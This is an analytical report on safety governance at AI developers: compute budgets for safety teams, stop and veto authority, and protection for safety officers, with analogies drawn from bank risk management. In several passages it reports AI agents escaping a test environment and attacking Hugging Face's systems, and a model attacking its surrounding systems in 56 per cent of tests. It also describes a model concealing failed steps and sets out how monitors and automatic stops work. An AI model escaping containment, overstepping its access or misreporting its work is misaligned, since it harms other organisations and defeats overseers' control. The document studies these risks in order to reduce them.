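The 37 per cent ceiling does not hold in every case. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a case that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions, but in which the best level of spending is close to 50 per cent of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition produced cases in which it is close to 100 per cent. Other mathematicians have shown that the ceiling holds for a wide range of formulas. Maryland Smith Research (2026) still presents the 37 per cent figure as a general guide.

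Willemson also points out that nobody has shown that either of the original formulas describes a real security problem. But under all of these formulas, whatever the exact percentage, a manager who bears less of the loss has less reason to spend.

The model fits AI less well in other ways. It assumes that the first dollar helps the most, but some safety work achieves little until it is nearly complete. A developer that monitors half of its training runs may miss the one in which an AI system escapes. The model also requires an estimate of the loss and its probability, and developers cannot reliably put a dollar figure on the loss from most AI behaviour. It multiplies the two, so it treats a small chance of ruin as equivalent to a moderate loss that is certain, which few people would accept for a catastrophe.

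Even where managers can estimate the risk, spending should not always rise with it. A moderately vulnerable system may deserve more money than a highly vulnerable one if spending on it buys more protection. An officer who asks for a larger budget therefore has to show how much protection the extra money would buy, as well as how serious the danger is.

### Computing power as a safety budget

At an AI developer, safety staff need computing power as well as money. They may have to run a model thousands of times to find a rare fault, or train several versions to discover the cause. The training team cannot use the same chips at the same time, so a head of research who controls the queue for them can delay a safety test without changing anyone's budget. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should give the people responsible for managing risk adequate resources, including computing power,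 but the code does not set an amount.

In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. Because this amount was fixed, its share of the total would shrink as the company grew. If a developer triples its computing power, 20 per cent of the old total is less than 7 per cent of the new one.

The team apparently did not receive even that amount. When Jan Leike left in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Citing anonymous people familiar with the team, Fortune reported the same month that it had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. Outsiders would need OpenAI's own usage records to check their account.

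In August 2026 OpenAI announced new safety monitoring, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power a run needs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying. OpenAI made it mandatory for all reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as one called Sol. From 7 August OpenAI also monitored Astra, a more capable model then in development, whenever it was used with tools.

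Constantin says the monitoring takes a fifth of the computing power. If the 20 per cent comes on top of the run itself, the monitoring takes a sixth of the total. Either share is substantial, and OpenAI agreed to commit it only after an accident in which one of its models broke into Hugging Face. That model had not been under this monitoring because, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

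The two 20 per cent figures were for different things. Superalignment's share was for research the team would choose itself, including research that might have shown the company's plans to be unsafe. The monitoring overhead is for watching models the company has already decided to train. Monitoring gives safety researchers alerts to investigate, but no computing power for their own experiments.

### Safety staff

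Computing power is of little use without people who know what to test, but published figures on safety staff are rare. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained by August 2024. Kokotajlo said that people had given up individually and that there was no coordinated walkout. OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its record of providing safe and capable systems.

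The estimate comes from a critic who had left OpenAI four months earlier. It covers only the staff concerned with long-term risks, not those who worked on the safety of existing products, and it is too old to indicate OpenAI's staffing in 2026. But it does show how a safety budget can shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. When researchers resign, a company can leave their posts empty for months, and other teams can use any computing power set aside for them.

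### How each kind of budget can be cut

A developer can give its safety staff computing power in three main ways: as a discretionary grant, a fixed share of the total, or part of the budget for every training run.

With a discretionary grant, the safety team asks an executive for computing power when it needs it. This is flexible, and after an alarming test result the team might get far more than a fixed share would have provided. But it is also the easiest budget to cut, because the executive can refuse the next request, or approve it for the week after the release, without having to tell anyone else. The team is most likely to lose computing power just before a launch, when its tests matter most and the training team wants the same chips.

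A safety team with a fixed share of the company's computing power doesn't have to justify every experiment to the people whose work it is checking. An executive can't openly cut the share without breaking a promise, but the company can reduce it less visibly by calculating it from an old total, counting ordinary product testing as safety work, or delivering the computing power late. It can also close the team, as OpenAI did with Superalignment less than a year after making its promise. A share protects the team better if someone outside the research department regularly compares the computing hours promised with the hours used. A fixed share can also be wasteful, since a team with too few researchers may be unable to use all of it.

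When a developer builds the cost of a precaution into every run, as OpenAI did with its monitoring, the people who want the run also pay for it. This comes closest to solving the problem of the CIO who bears only 30 per cent of the loss, because the research department can no longer save computing power by leaving the precaution out. The cost also grows with the run, so a developer that doubles its training also doubles its monitoring without new negotiations.

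The weak point of a built-in cost is the rule for which runs must include it. A company can raise the threshold, examine fewer tokens or judge that a new model falls just below the limit. Researchers have more reason to press for such changes as runs become more expensive. OpenAI's experience with Hugging Face also shows that a company can leave out a dangerous model by honest mistake, because it must estimate what a model can do before it finishes testing it.

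Precautions that every powerful model needs, such as monitoring, fit best in the budget for each run, while research with unpredictable results is better suited to a fixed share of computing power. A developer probably needs both, along with an emergency reserve that the safety officer can use without asking the head of research. The safety officer should also have to agree before anyone exempts a run from monitoring. Otherwise, the research department could save a sixth of its computing power by deciding that its own model was not dangerous enough to monitor.

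## The power to stop a training run or a release

Stop authority is the right to halt a training run, a release or a system in use. An officer who must agree before anyone exempts a run from monitoring has a small amount of it. A company can grant an officer far more, or only the right to give advice. The difference matters when an officer with good evidence and a senior post has still failed to persuade the people in charge.

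### From advice to automatic stops

Suppose a safety officer notices that a model in training has begun to leave failed steps out of its reports. An officer who can only advise writes to the head of training, who may ignore the advice. An officer with a right of escalation can take the matter to the chief executive or the board, but the run continues while they decide. If the company requires joint approval, the next stage cannot begin until both the head of training and the officer have signed. If the officer has a veto, one objection stops the run. With an automatic stop, the company decides beforehand which events halt a run, and the run halts when one of them occurs, even if nobody objects.

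A single refusal is enough to stop a run under either joint approval or a veto. But if the officer is ill, overworked or unaware of the run, it waits under joint approval and goes ahead under a veto.

Somebody must also be able to lift a stop. But an officer who halts a run achieves little if the head of training can restart it the next day or redefine the alert so that it no longer counts.

### Risk managers who could refuse a mortgage

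The best evidence that such a power works comes from home loans. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) studied 75,000 mortgage applications at a major European bank. If an application looked risky on facts the bank could score, as opposed to a loan officer's impressions, it needed approval from the bank's risk management department. The threshold was sharp, and applications on the safer side of it did not need that approval.

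Borrowers just above and just below the cutoff are almost identical, as in Keys and colleagues' comparison around a credit score of 620, but risk managers examined only the loans on one side. If those loans defaulted much less often, the risk managers' involvement is the most likely reason.

The bank also moved its threshold during the period, so Berg could compare loans of the same riskiness before and after they came under review, and allow for changes that affected all the bank's loans. Involving risk management cut the default rate by more than 50 per cent.

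Berg's explanation for the result is that an employee who has to both find new borrowers and screen them tends to neglect the screening, particularly if the bank rewards new business. Giving the screening to someone else removes the conflict.

This is stronger evidence than the studies of chief risk officers (CROs), because it isolates the effect of involving risk managers in a decision. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no benefit when the law forced banks to appoint a CRO. Both results can be true if a risk department helps mainly when the business cannot go ahead without it.

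The study covers only one bank, though, and the effect applies to loans near the threshold. A lower default rate also does not show that the bank gained overall, since risk managers may reject people who would have repaid. Mortgages are easier to judge than AI models because a bank handles thousands of similar applications and eventually learns which borrowers stop paying. But a developer releases only a handful of major models a year and may never learn whether a model it held back would have done harm.

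### Limits that did not stop the trading

JPMorgan Chase had many risk limits in 2012, but they did not stop its traders. The bank's Chief Investment Office built up an enormous position in credit derivatives and lost at least $6.2 billion on it. Other traders nicknamed the London trader behind the position the "London Whale". The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013), in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels between January and April 2012.

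Managers ignored some breaches and responded to others by raising the limit. In January the unit pushed the whole bank over its limit for value at risk, an estimate of how much the bank could lose on a bad day. The bank raised the limit temporarily and then adopted a new model for the unit that roughly halved its estimated risk, although the traders had not reduced their position. By another measure, the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A risk officer thought this figure looked like "garbage", but it was close to the actual loss.

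Ina Drew, who ran the JPMorgan unit, told the traders to stop on 23 March, after almost three months of breaches. The order came from her as head of the business, not from a risk officer. The bank's risk function did not obviously lack standing, since JPMorgan had scored far above average on Ellul and Yerramilli's index of risk management before the financial crisis.

At Berg's bank, a risk manager had to approve a risky mortgage before it could go ahead. At JPMorgan, trading beyond a limit continued until somebody intervened. The two businesses differ in too many ways to attribute the outcomes to this alone, but both situations exist at an AI developer. A release is like the mortgage, because the company can withhold it until somebody approves it. A training run is more like the trading position, because it continues from day to day and costs more to abandon the longer it has run.

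### What a veto adds, in numbers

Suppose a reviewer catches 80 per cent of unsafe releases. If the reviewer can only advise and executives override half of the objections, the company stops 40 per cent of unsafe releases and lets 60 per cent through. A veto would reduce the share that gets through to the 20 per cent that the reviewer misses.

Giving more reviewers a veto can stop more unsafe releases, but it also blocks more safe ones. If three reviewers each miss 20 per cent of unsafe releases, independently of one another, and any of them can veto, an unsafe release has a 0.8 per cent chance of getting past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If each also objects to 10 per cent of safe releases, again independently, a safe release has about a 73 per cent chance of getting past all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the company blocks about 27 per cent of its safe releases.

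| Rule | Unsafe releases that get through | Safe releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, half of all objections overridden | 60% | 5% |
| One reviewer with a veto | 20% | 10% |
| Three reviewers, any one can veto | 0.8% | 27% |
| Three reviewers, two must object | 10.4% | 2.8% |

Whether three vetoes are worth having depends on how common and how harmful unsafe releases are. If 5 of every 100 planned releases are unsafe, a single veto stops 4 of them and blocks between 9 and 10 safe releases. Three vetoes stop nearly all 5 but block about 26 safe ones. The two additional reviewers therefore catch about one more unsafe release and cause about 16 more needless delays. Those delays are worth accepting if the model might attack another company's computers, but not if the danger is that a chatbot will irritate its users.

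These figures depend on the reviewers making different mistakes. If all three read the same test results and the tests miss a problem, all three will miss it. If their blind spots are identical, 20 per cent of unsafe releases get through, the same as with a single reviewer. The reviewers may still raise false alarms on different occasions, so the company could face most of the delays without the extra safety. Even partly shared blind spots limit the benefit of adding vetoes. If no reviewer can detect 10 per cent of unsafe releases, because nobody has invented a test for the fault, more vetoes can never bring the failure rate below 10 per cent. A developer may therefore gain more from a second reviewer who runs different tests than from one who reads the same results.

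The case for a veto also depends on how well executives judge objections. In the first row of the table, they override correct warnings and false alarms equally often. If they instead overrode 90 per cent of false alarms but only 10 per cent of correct warnings, 28 per cent of unsafe releases would get through and the company would block 1 per cent of safe ones. Many companies would prefer that to a veto. But executives who want a release have a motive to see a correct warning as a false alarm, and nobody has measured how often those at AI developers do so.

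Reviewers may also behave differently under each rule. A reviewer who can only advise may mention a slight unease, knowing that others will weigh it, but the same reviewer may keep quiet without overwhelming evidence if an objection will cancel the launch.

### The flattering update that testers doubted

In April 2025, OpenAI's executives overrode advice when they released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had launched the update despite its expert testers' doubts because trial users had reacted well, and called this the wrong decision.

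The favourable evidence was less independent than it looked. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. User approval was therefore part of both the training and the testing. The expert testers were the reviewers who might catch what user approval missed, but they had no power to stop the launch.

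OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A developer can correct a bad release this quickly only while it runs the model on its own computers, because it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

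Afterwards OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It would treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user tests looked good. Under this policy, a tester's unease counts for more than it did in April 2025. When it made the promise, OpenAI did not say which officer would decide whether the unease was serious enough to block a launch.

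### Who decides under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Decision rights are clearer for the most severe risks. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published nine days before the flattering update, the Safety Advisory Group advises, "OpenAI Leadership" decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. It can recommend a release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. The framework defines "OpenAI Leadership" as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person also accepts any remaining risk, so on paper these decisions have a single risk owner.

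The framework rules out a "filibuster", so the group cannot hold up a release by withholding its advice. The chief executive or the designated person appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms and need reappointment to stay on. The group must try to reduce the risk with recommendations that are as targeted and undisruptive as possible. This requirement discourages frivolous objections, but it may also lead members to ask for another safeguard when they would prefer a delay.

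One part of OpenAI's framework comes closer to an automatic stop. It defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. People must still judge whether a model has reached either level, using all the evidence and not a test score alone.

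OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Under OpenAI's framework, a harm is severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, so the company's promise about behaviour that would block a launch is separate from the framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was planning to change it.

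### Hugging Face and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a group of its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face's computer systems (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack, but it had been testing the models without them.

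OpenAI then paused several kinds of work, starting with research runs in which a model could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff examined each run before letting it resume.

OpenAI had a further reason to stop on the evening of 6 August, when it decided that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in its forthcoming model Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was pausing any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking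 ability.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the last pause in the table followed another containment failure, in which a research model gained limited internet access.

| Work that OpenAI paused in 2026 | How long the pause lasted |
|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | From just after the July attack until each run met new controls |
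| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Work on Astra below the new security standard | From 7 August until each piece of work met the standard |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |

OpenAI did not identify who ordered the August pauses. Its posts say that "we" paused the work, and under the framework the final decision would have been made by the chief executive, Sam Altman, or somebody acting for him. The August rules also gave lower-level staff a role in emergencies. If the monitoring system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it would page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expected them to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This rule gave doubt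 more weight than OpenAI had given it in April 2025, when it treated its testers' doubts as too weak a reason to delay.

OpenAI wrote that the pauses came at great cost and delayed its research, so a developer evidently can interrupt its most valuable work. But an attack on another company had already persuaded the executives that they should pause. A safety officer's right to stop work matters most when the officer is worried and the executives are not, and the pauses did not test that situation.

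They also left much to the executives' discretion. Under the framework, OpenAI should halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August the company had not yet concluded that Astra was at that level, and it let some training continue under stricter controls. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it announced both that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but two weeks before the announcement it still described the update as future work.

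OpenAI had evidence for its confidence. It built tests in which a model facing a very hard or impossible hacking task could attack the surrounding systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but the company that wanted to release Astra also designed the tests, ran them and decided what result was good enough. An independent reviewer with a veto might have reached the same conclusion, but outsiders would have had more reason to trust it.

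### A veto for each senior reviewer

On 28 September, during the last of these pauses, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines that would spread the power to stop a training run more widely. A developer would have to produce structured safety documents, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI calls them a "north star" and accepts that it may be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

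The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn gives the fullest account of the procedure, by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

1. The safety case covers how the company trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Somebody else writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
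4. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company immediately starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The company assigns someone to write the dissent, so criticism is part of that person's job. In many organisations, a specialist with doubts has to volunteer an objection and risk annoying colleagues. The written dissent also gives auditors and the board's safety committee a document they can read later. However, an assigned critic may argue half-heartedly, and the training team can answer an objection without changing anything.

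OpenAI would also make the leaders who run the training accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and count both in their performance appraisals. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) says the aim is to give training teams their own reason to work on safety. This strengthens the first line, much as charging the chief information officer for the whole cost of a breach would. The effect depends largely on how heavily the appraisal weighs safety against a model's success.

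The three vetoes are unlikely to work as well as the three in the table, because the reviewers would all read the same safety case and rely largely on the same monitoring. The reviewers may also depend on one another. After OpenAI's July reorganisation, the head of safety reported to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. If Glaese also sits on the review as the vice-president of research, the head of safety may have to veto a run that Glaese wants. The dissent would help if its author ran new tests, because these would add evidence that the training team had not chosen.

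It is also unclear whether a veto would bind the chief executive. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designated person makes the final decisions, with or without the Safety Advisory Group. All three reviewers report to Altman, directly or indirectly. If Altman could overrule the head of safety in private, the veto would amount to strong advice. Requiring any override to go to the board in writing would make casual overrides harder.

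When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still putting them into practice and expected them to change. Soon afterwards, that autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead the work as co-lead of the safety-case programme, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

### Stops that need no decision

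Under the August rules, a run paused after an alarm only if a person paused it. The September guidelines pause the run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. A company that understaffs its night shift would then lose training time, whereas before, the run would have continued unsupervised.

The weak point is the word "acknowledges", because an engineer woken at night can acknowledge an alert with one click and not investigate it. A stricter rule would keep the run paused until somebody had recorded why the alert was false. Human reviewers at Anthropic sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and frequent automatic pauses could encourage the same habit. If a developer ran 2,000 jobs a day and its monitor wrongly stopped one in every 200, staff would have to clear ten needless stops a day and would soon expect the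 next one to be needless too.

OpenAI has also built a central system, *Control Room*, for stopping models quickly. The system, which the company described in November, tracks the models running on its research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It is designed to stop that output even if Control Room itself fails. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and that jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

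The 35 seconds begin only after somebody has decided to act. Under the August rules, an alert could take 30 minutes to arrive and the teams then had another 30 minutes to investigate, so a model could continue for about an hour before anyone decided to stop it. For the most dangerous events, such as an escape to the internet, an automatic stop saves most of that time.

With an automatic stop, the safety officer also doesn't have to persuade the head of research in the middle of an emergency, because the two of them agreed on the rule before either knew which run it would affect. They can argue later about whether to restart the run, when the facts are clearer and the run is no longer doing any damage. The officer needs a say in that decision, or the research department could restart the run as soon as the alarm had stopped. The officer also needs a say in any change to the alarm's threshold,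 since JPMorgan's managers raised theirs when it got in their way.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, found that all three developers it covered had set conditions for halting development or release if their precautions were inadequate. According to a later edition, twelve companies had published policies of this general kind by March 2025. The policies differ more in who decides whether a condition has been met.

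Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must jointly approve each risk report. As written, this gives the officer more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has, because the chief executive's approval alone is not enough. In the arithmetic above, the officer resembles a single reviewer with a veto. But there is no procedure for a disagreement, so the strength of that veto would be unclear until somebody used it.

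Anthropic needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to rely heavily on the argument that other developers already create much the same risk. OpenAI sets conditions for using a similar argument, including a public acknowledgement, but leaves the decision with the chief executive. Anthropic's rule seems safer, since an executive under pressure from a competitor is poorly placed to judge whether that competitor's behaviour is a good excuse.

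Google DeepMind also requires approval before the general release of a model that has reached a dangerous level of ability. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a corporate governance body must first judge the model's safety case adequate. The framework mentions three councils that might review the company's response to such a model, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google, but doesn't specify which of them makes the final decision.

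| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who else can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The board can reverse the decision |
| OpenAI, September 2026 guidelines for training | Author of the written dissent | Senior reviewers | Each reviewer has a veto, and unanswered alerts pause the run |
| Anthropic | Internal specialists and reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | The board and the trust must also approve some reports |
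| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not specified | A corporate governance body | Not specified |

Google DeepMind's rule has the right default, because a dangerous model stays unreleased until somebody approves its safety case. Berg's bank had the same default for risky mortgages, but it also gave the decision to people outside the part of the business that wanted to make the loan. Google DeepMind's wording would let the executives who want the release lead the council that decides.

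## Protection from dismissal, and personal liability

A veto does little good if the executives who want a release can dismiss the officer who blocks it. The officer may decide not to use the veto, and the company's records will then show only that nobody objected.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), distinguished the formal right to make a decision from real control over it. Augustin Landier, David Sraer and David Thesmar examined a similar problem in banks in *Financial Risk Management* (2009), and argued that a formally independent risk department can still fail to restrain traders if it lacks real power.

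At the French bank Société Générale, the staff who checked trades did not work for the traders, yet Jérôme Kerviel's unauthorised positions cost the bank €4.9 billion in January 2008. The bank's controls produced more than 70 alerts about the trades, but staff generally accepted Kerviel's explanations. They deferred to a trader who could not dismiss them, so protecting an officer's job solves only part of the problem.

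### What an objection can cost the officer

Suppose a safety officer would lose $1 million in pay and future prospects if the company dismissed them. If the officer sees a 20 per cent chance of dismissal for blocking a launch, blocking it has an expected cost of $200,000. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the model does serious harm, and a 30 per cent chance that the company then dismisses the officer for missing the danger, keeping quiet has an expected cost of only $30,000.

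The company could make the two costs equal by cutting the chance of dismissal for objecting from 20 per cent to 3 per cent. If it punished silence instead, it would have to raise the officer's loss after an accident from $1 million to about $6.7 million. The penalty has to be that large because the accident is unlikely and the blame uncertain, whereas a dismissal for objecting could come within days.

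Most officers also care about the people a model might hurt, so the example exaggerates the temptation to keep quiet. It also leaves out smaller punishments, such as a poor appraisal, which are more common than dismissal and harder to prove.

### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, one of Britain's largest banks, until its chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in November 2004. HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008, and Lloyds TSB took it over with the help of public money. In February 2009 Moore told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that he had warned the HBOS board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. He said he had lost his job for raising these concerns and that his successor, Jo Dawson, came from sales and had never been a risk manager.

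HBOS said instead that Moore had lost his post in a reorganisation. The accounting firm KPMG had investigated his claims at the bank's request and found no evidence that Crosby had dismissed him for his warnings. Moore replied that KPMG was also the bank's auditor and so had a business relationship to protect. Crosby also denied the allegations, but resigned as deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, the day after Moore's evidence became public. Moore had brought a legal claim under Britain's whistleblowing law, which HBOS settled on confidential terms, so no court decided why he lost his job.

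Later official findings supported much of Moore's criticism of the bank. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *An accident waiting to happen* (2013) that the central risk department had lower status than the business divisions and that its successive heads lacked the experience to challenge them. It considered these weaknesses a matter of design, for which it held Crosby responsible. A 2015 review by the Bank of England's regulatory arm and the Financial Conduct Authority criticised the board for putting growth ahead of control.

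These findings do not establish that keeping Moore would have saved HBOS. His work dealt largely with how the bank sold its products, whereas the bank's biggest losses came from loans to companies, especially in commercial property. But the bank could dismiss him, choose his successor and appoint the firm that investigated his complaint, so other risk staff had reason to be careful about criticising it, even if it used all three powers honestly.

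### Rules on removing an officer

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, tried to limit this power. Its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) recommend that the board or its risk committee approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer (CRO). They also recommend that a bank disclose a CRO's removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. European Union law makes part of this binding by barring a bank from removing its head of risk without the prior approval of the board members who oversee management.

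Under these rules a chief executive can still dismiss a CRO, but has to persuade other people first. Discussing the dismissal with the supervisor may be the most useful part, because the bank can explain a sensitive case in private to someone it does not employ. The rules would have protected Moore less if the HBOS directors shared Crosby's view of him. AI developers in the United States have no supervisor of this kind.

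The EU gives more explicit protection to data protection officers, who check how an organisation handles personal information. The General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, forbids employers to dismiss or penalise these officers for doing their job, or to instruct them on how to do it. According to official guidance, a penalty can be as small as a delayed promotion. The officer reports to the highest level of management and may hold another post only if the two roles do not conflict. In 2020 the Belgian data protection authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit, and so was checking decisions made in those departments.

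The protection only stops an employer from dismissing an officer for doing the job. The employer can still dismiss the officer for incompetence, theft or any other reason unconnected with the role, and an employer who resents the officer's work can use such a reason as a pretext. Germany prevents much of this by allowing employers to dismiss many data protection officers only for serious cause. In 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its officer, saying that it was restructuring and would outsource the work. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Germany could keep its stricter rule, and the German courts held the dismissal invalid.

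There is little evidence on what such protection achieves. In 2023 European data protection authorities questioned officers and their employers and analysed more than 17,000 replies. Most officers reported having the skills and training they needed, but the authorities also found officers with too few resources or too little independence, despite a legal right to both. The replies were self-reported, and there was no comparable group of unprotected officers. Counting dismissals would not help much either, because officers may keep their jobs by never objecting rather than because they are protected.

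A developer that copied these rules would have to cover more than dismissal. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, so the chief executive can remove one by letting the term expire. A company can also abolish the post or move its duties to someone else. A useful rule would require the board to hear from the officer, without the chief executive present, before approving any of these changes.

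### Two security chiefs in court

Personal liability, by contrast, exposes officers to penalties for staying silent or misleading people. Two American cases have shaped how chief information security officers (CISOs) think about this risk.

Joe Sullivan was Uber's security chief in November 2016, when hackers told the company that they had taken the details of about 57 million users and drivers. Ten days earlier, he had testified to the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating a previous breach at Uber. His team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. A year later, Uber's new chief executive dismissed Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

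In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the agency's investigation and concealing a crime. The judge sentenced him in 2023 to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025. Both convictions were for concealment, which an officer can avoid by telling investigators the truth. But prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time, who knew about the payment. The judge questioned this at the sentencing.

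The case against SolarWinds, a software company, worried honest officers more. In December 2020 the company discovered that hackers, whom the US government linked to Russia, had hidden malicious code in its updates. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued both SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown. It accused them of misleading investors by publicly overstating the company's defences. Its evidence included internal presentations in which Brown had frankly described weaknesses.

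In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but let the SEC pursue its claim about a security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, after Brown had been a defendant for two years, and said its decision did not necessarily reflect its view of other cases.

The SEC had a reasonable point, because investors can be misled when a company publishes a more favourable account of its security than it gives its own managers. But the officer who writes the frank internal account may not control the public one. If prosecutors use internal warnings mainly against the people who wrote them, other officers will give their warnings by phone instead of in writing. At an AI developer, this would damage the written dissents and safety cases that reviewers depend on.

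### Britain's regime for senior managers

Britain chose a broader form of liability after its banking failures. Since March 2016, its Senior Managers Regime has required banks to give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities and get a regulator's approval before the manager starts. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish the manager for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament had first planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but it dropped this before the regime began, so the regulator must prove they did not.

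The managers covered include the chief executive and the heads of the main businesses as well as the CRO, so a regulator investigating a bad loan book can start with the person who ran the lending. Sullivan and Brown were easier to single out because no comparable document set out their colleagues' responsibilities.

In 2023 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had locked many customers out of their accounts when it moved to a new computer system in 2018. A supplier had run much of the move, and the regulator found that Abarca had not made sure TSB properly checked whether the supplier was ready. Under a similar rule, an executive at Anthropic might have had to show what checks the company made before it ran its models in Irregular's faulty test environments.

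The regime can also protect people who report problems. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticised a senior recruit. Barclays also cut his bonus, but he kept his job.

Regulators have punished few people under the regime, so most of its effect would have to come from managers preparing in case regulators question them. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, a large majority of firms said that the regime had improved behaviour. But firms have an incentive to tell their regulator this, and no study has compared otherwise similar banks with and without the regime.

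### Care, candour and who takes the blame

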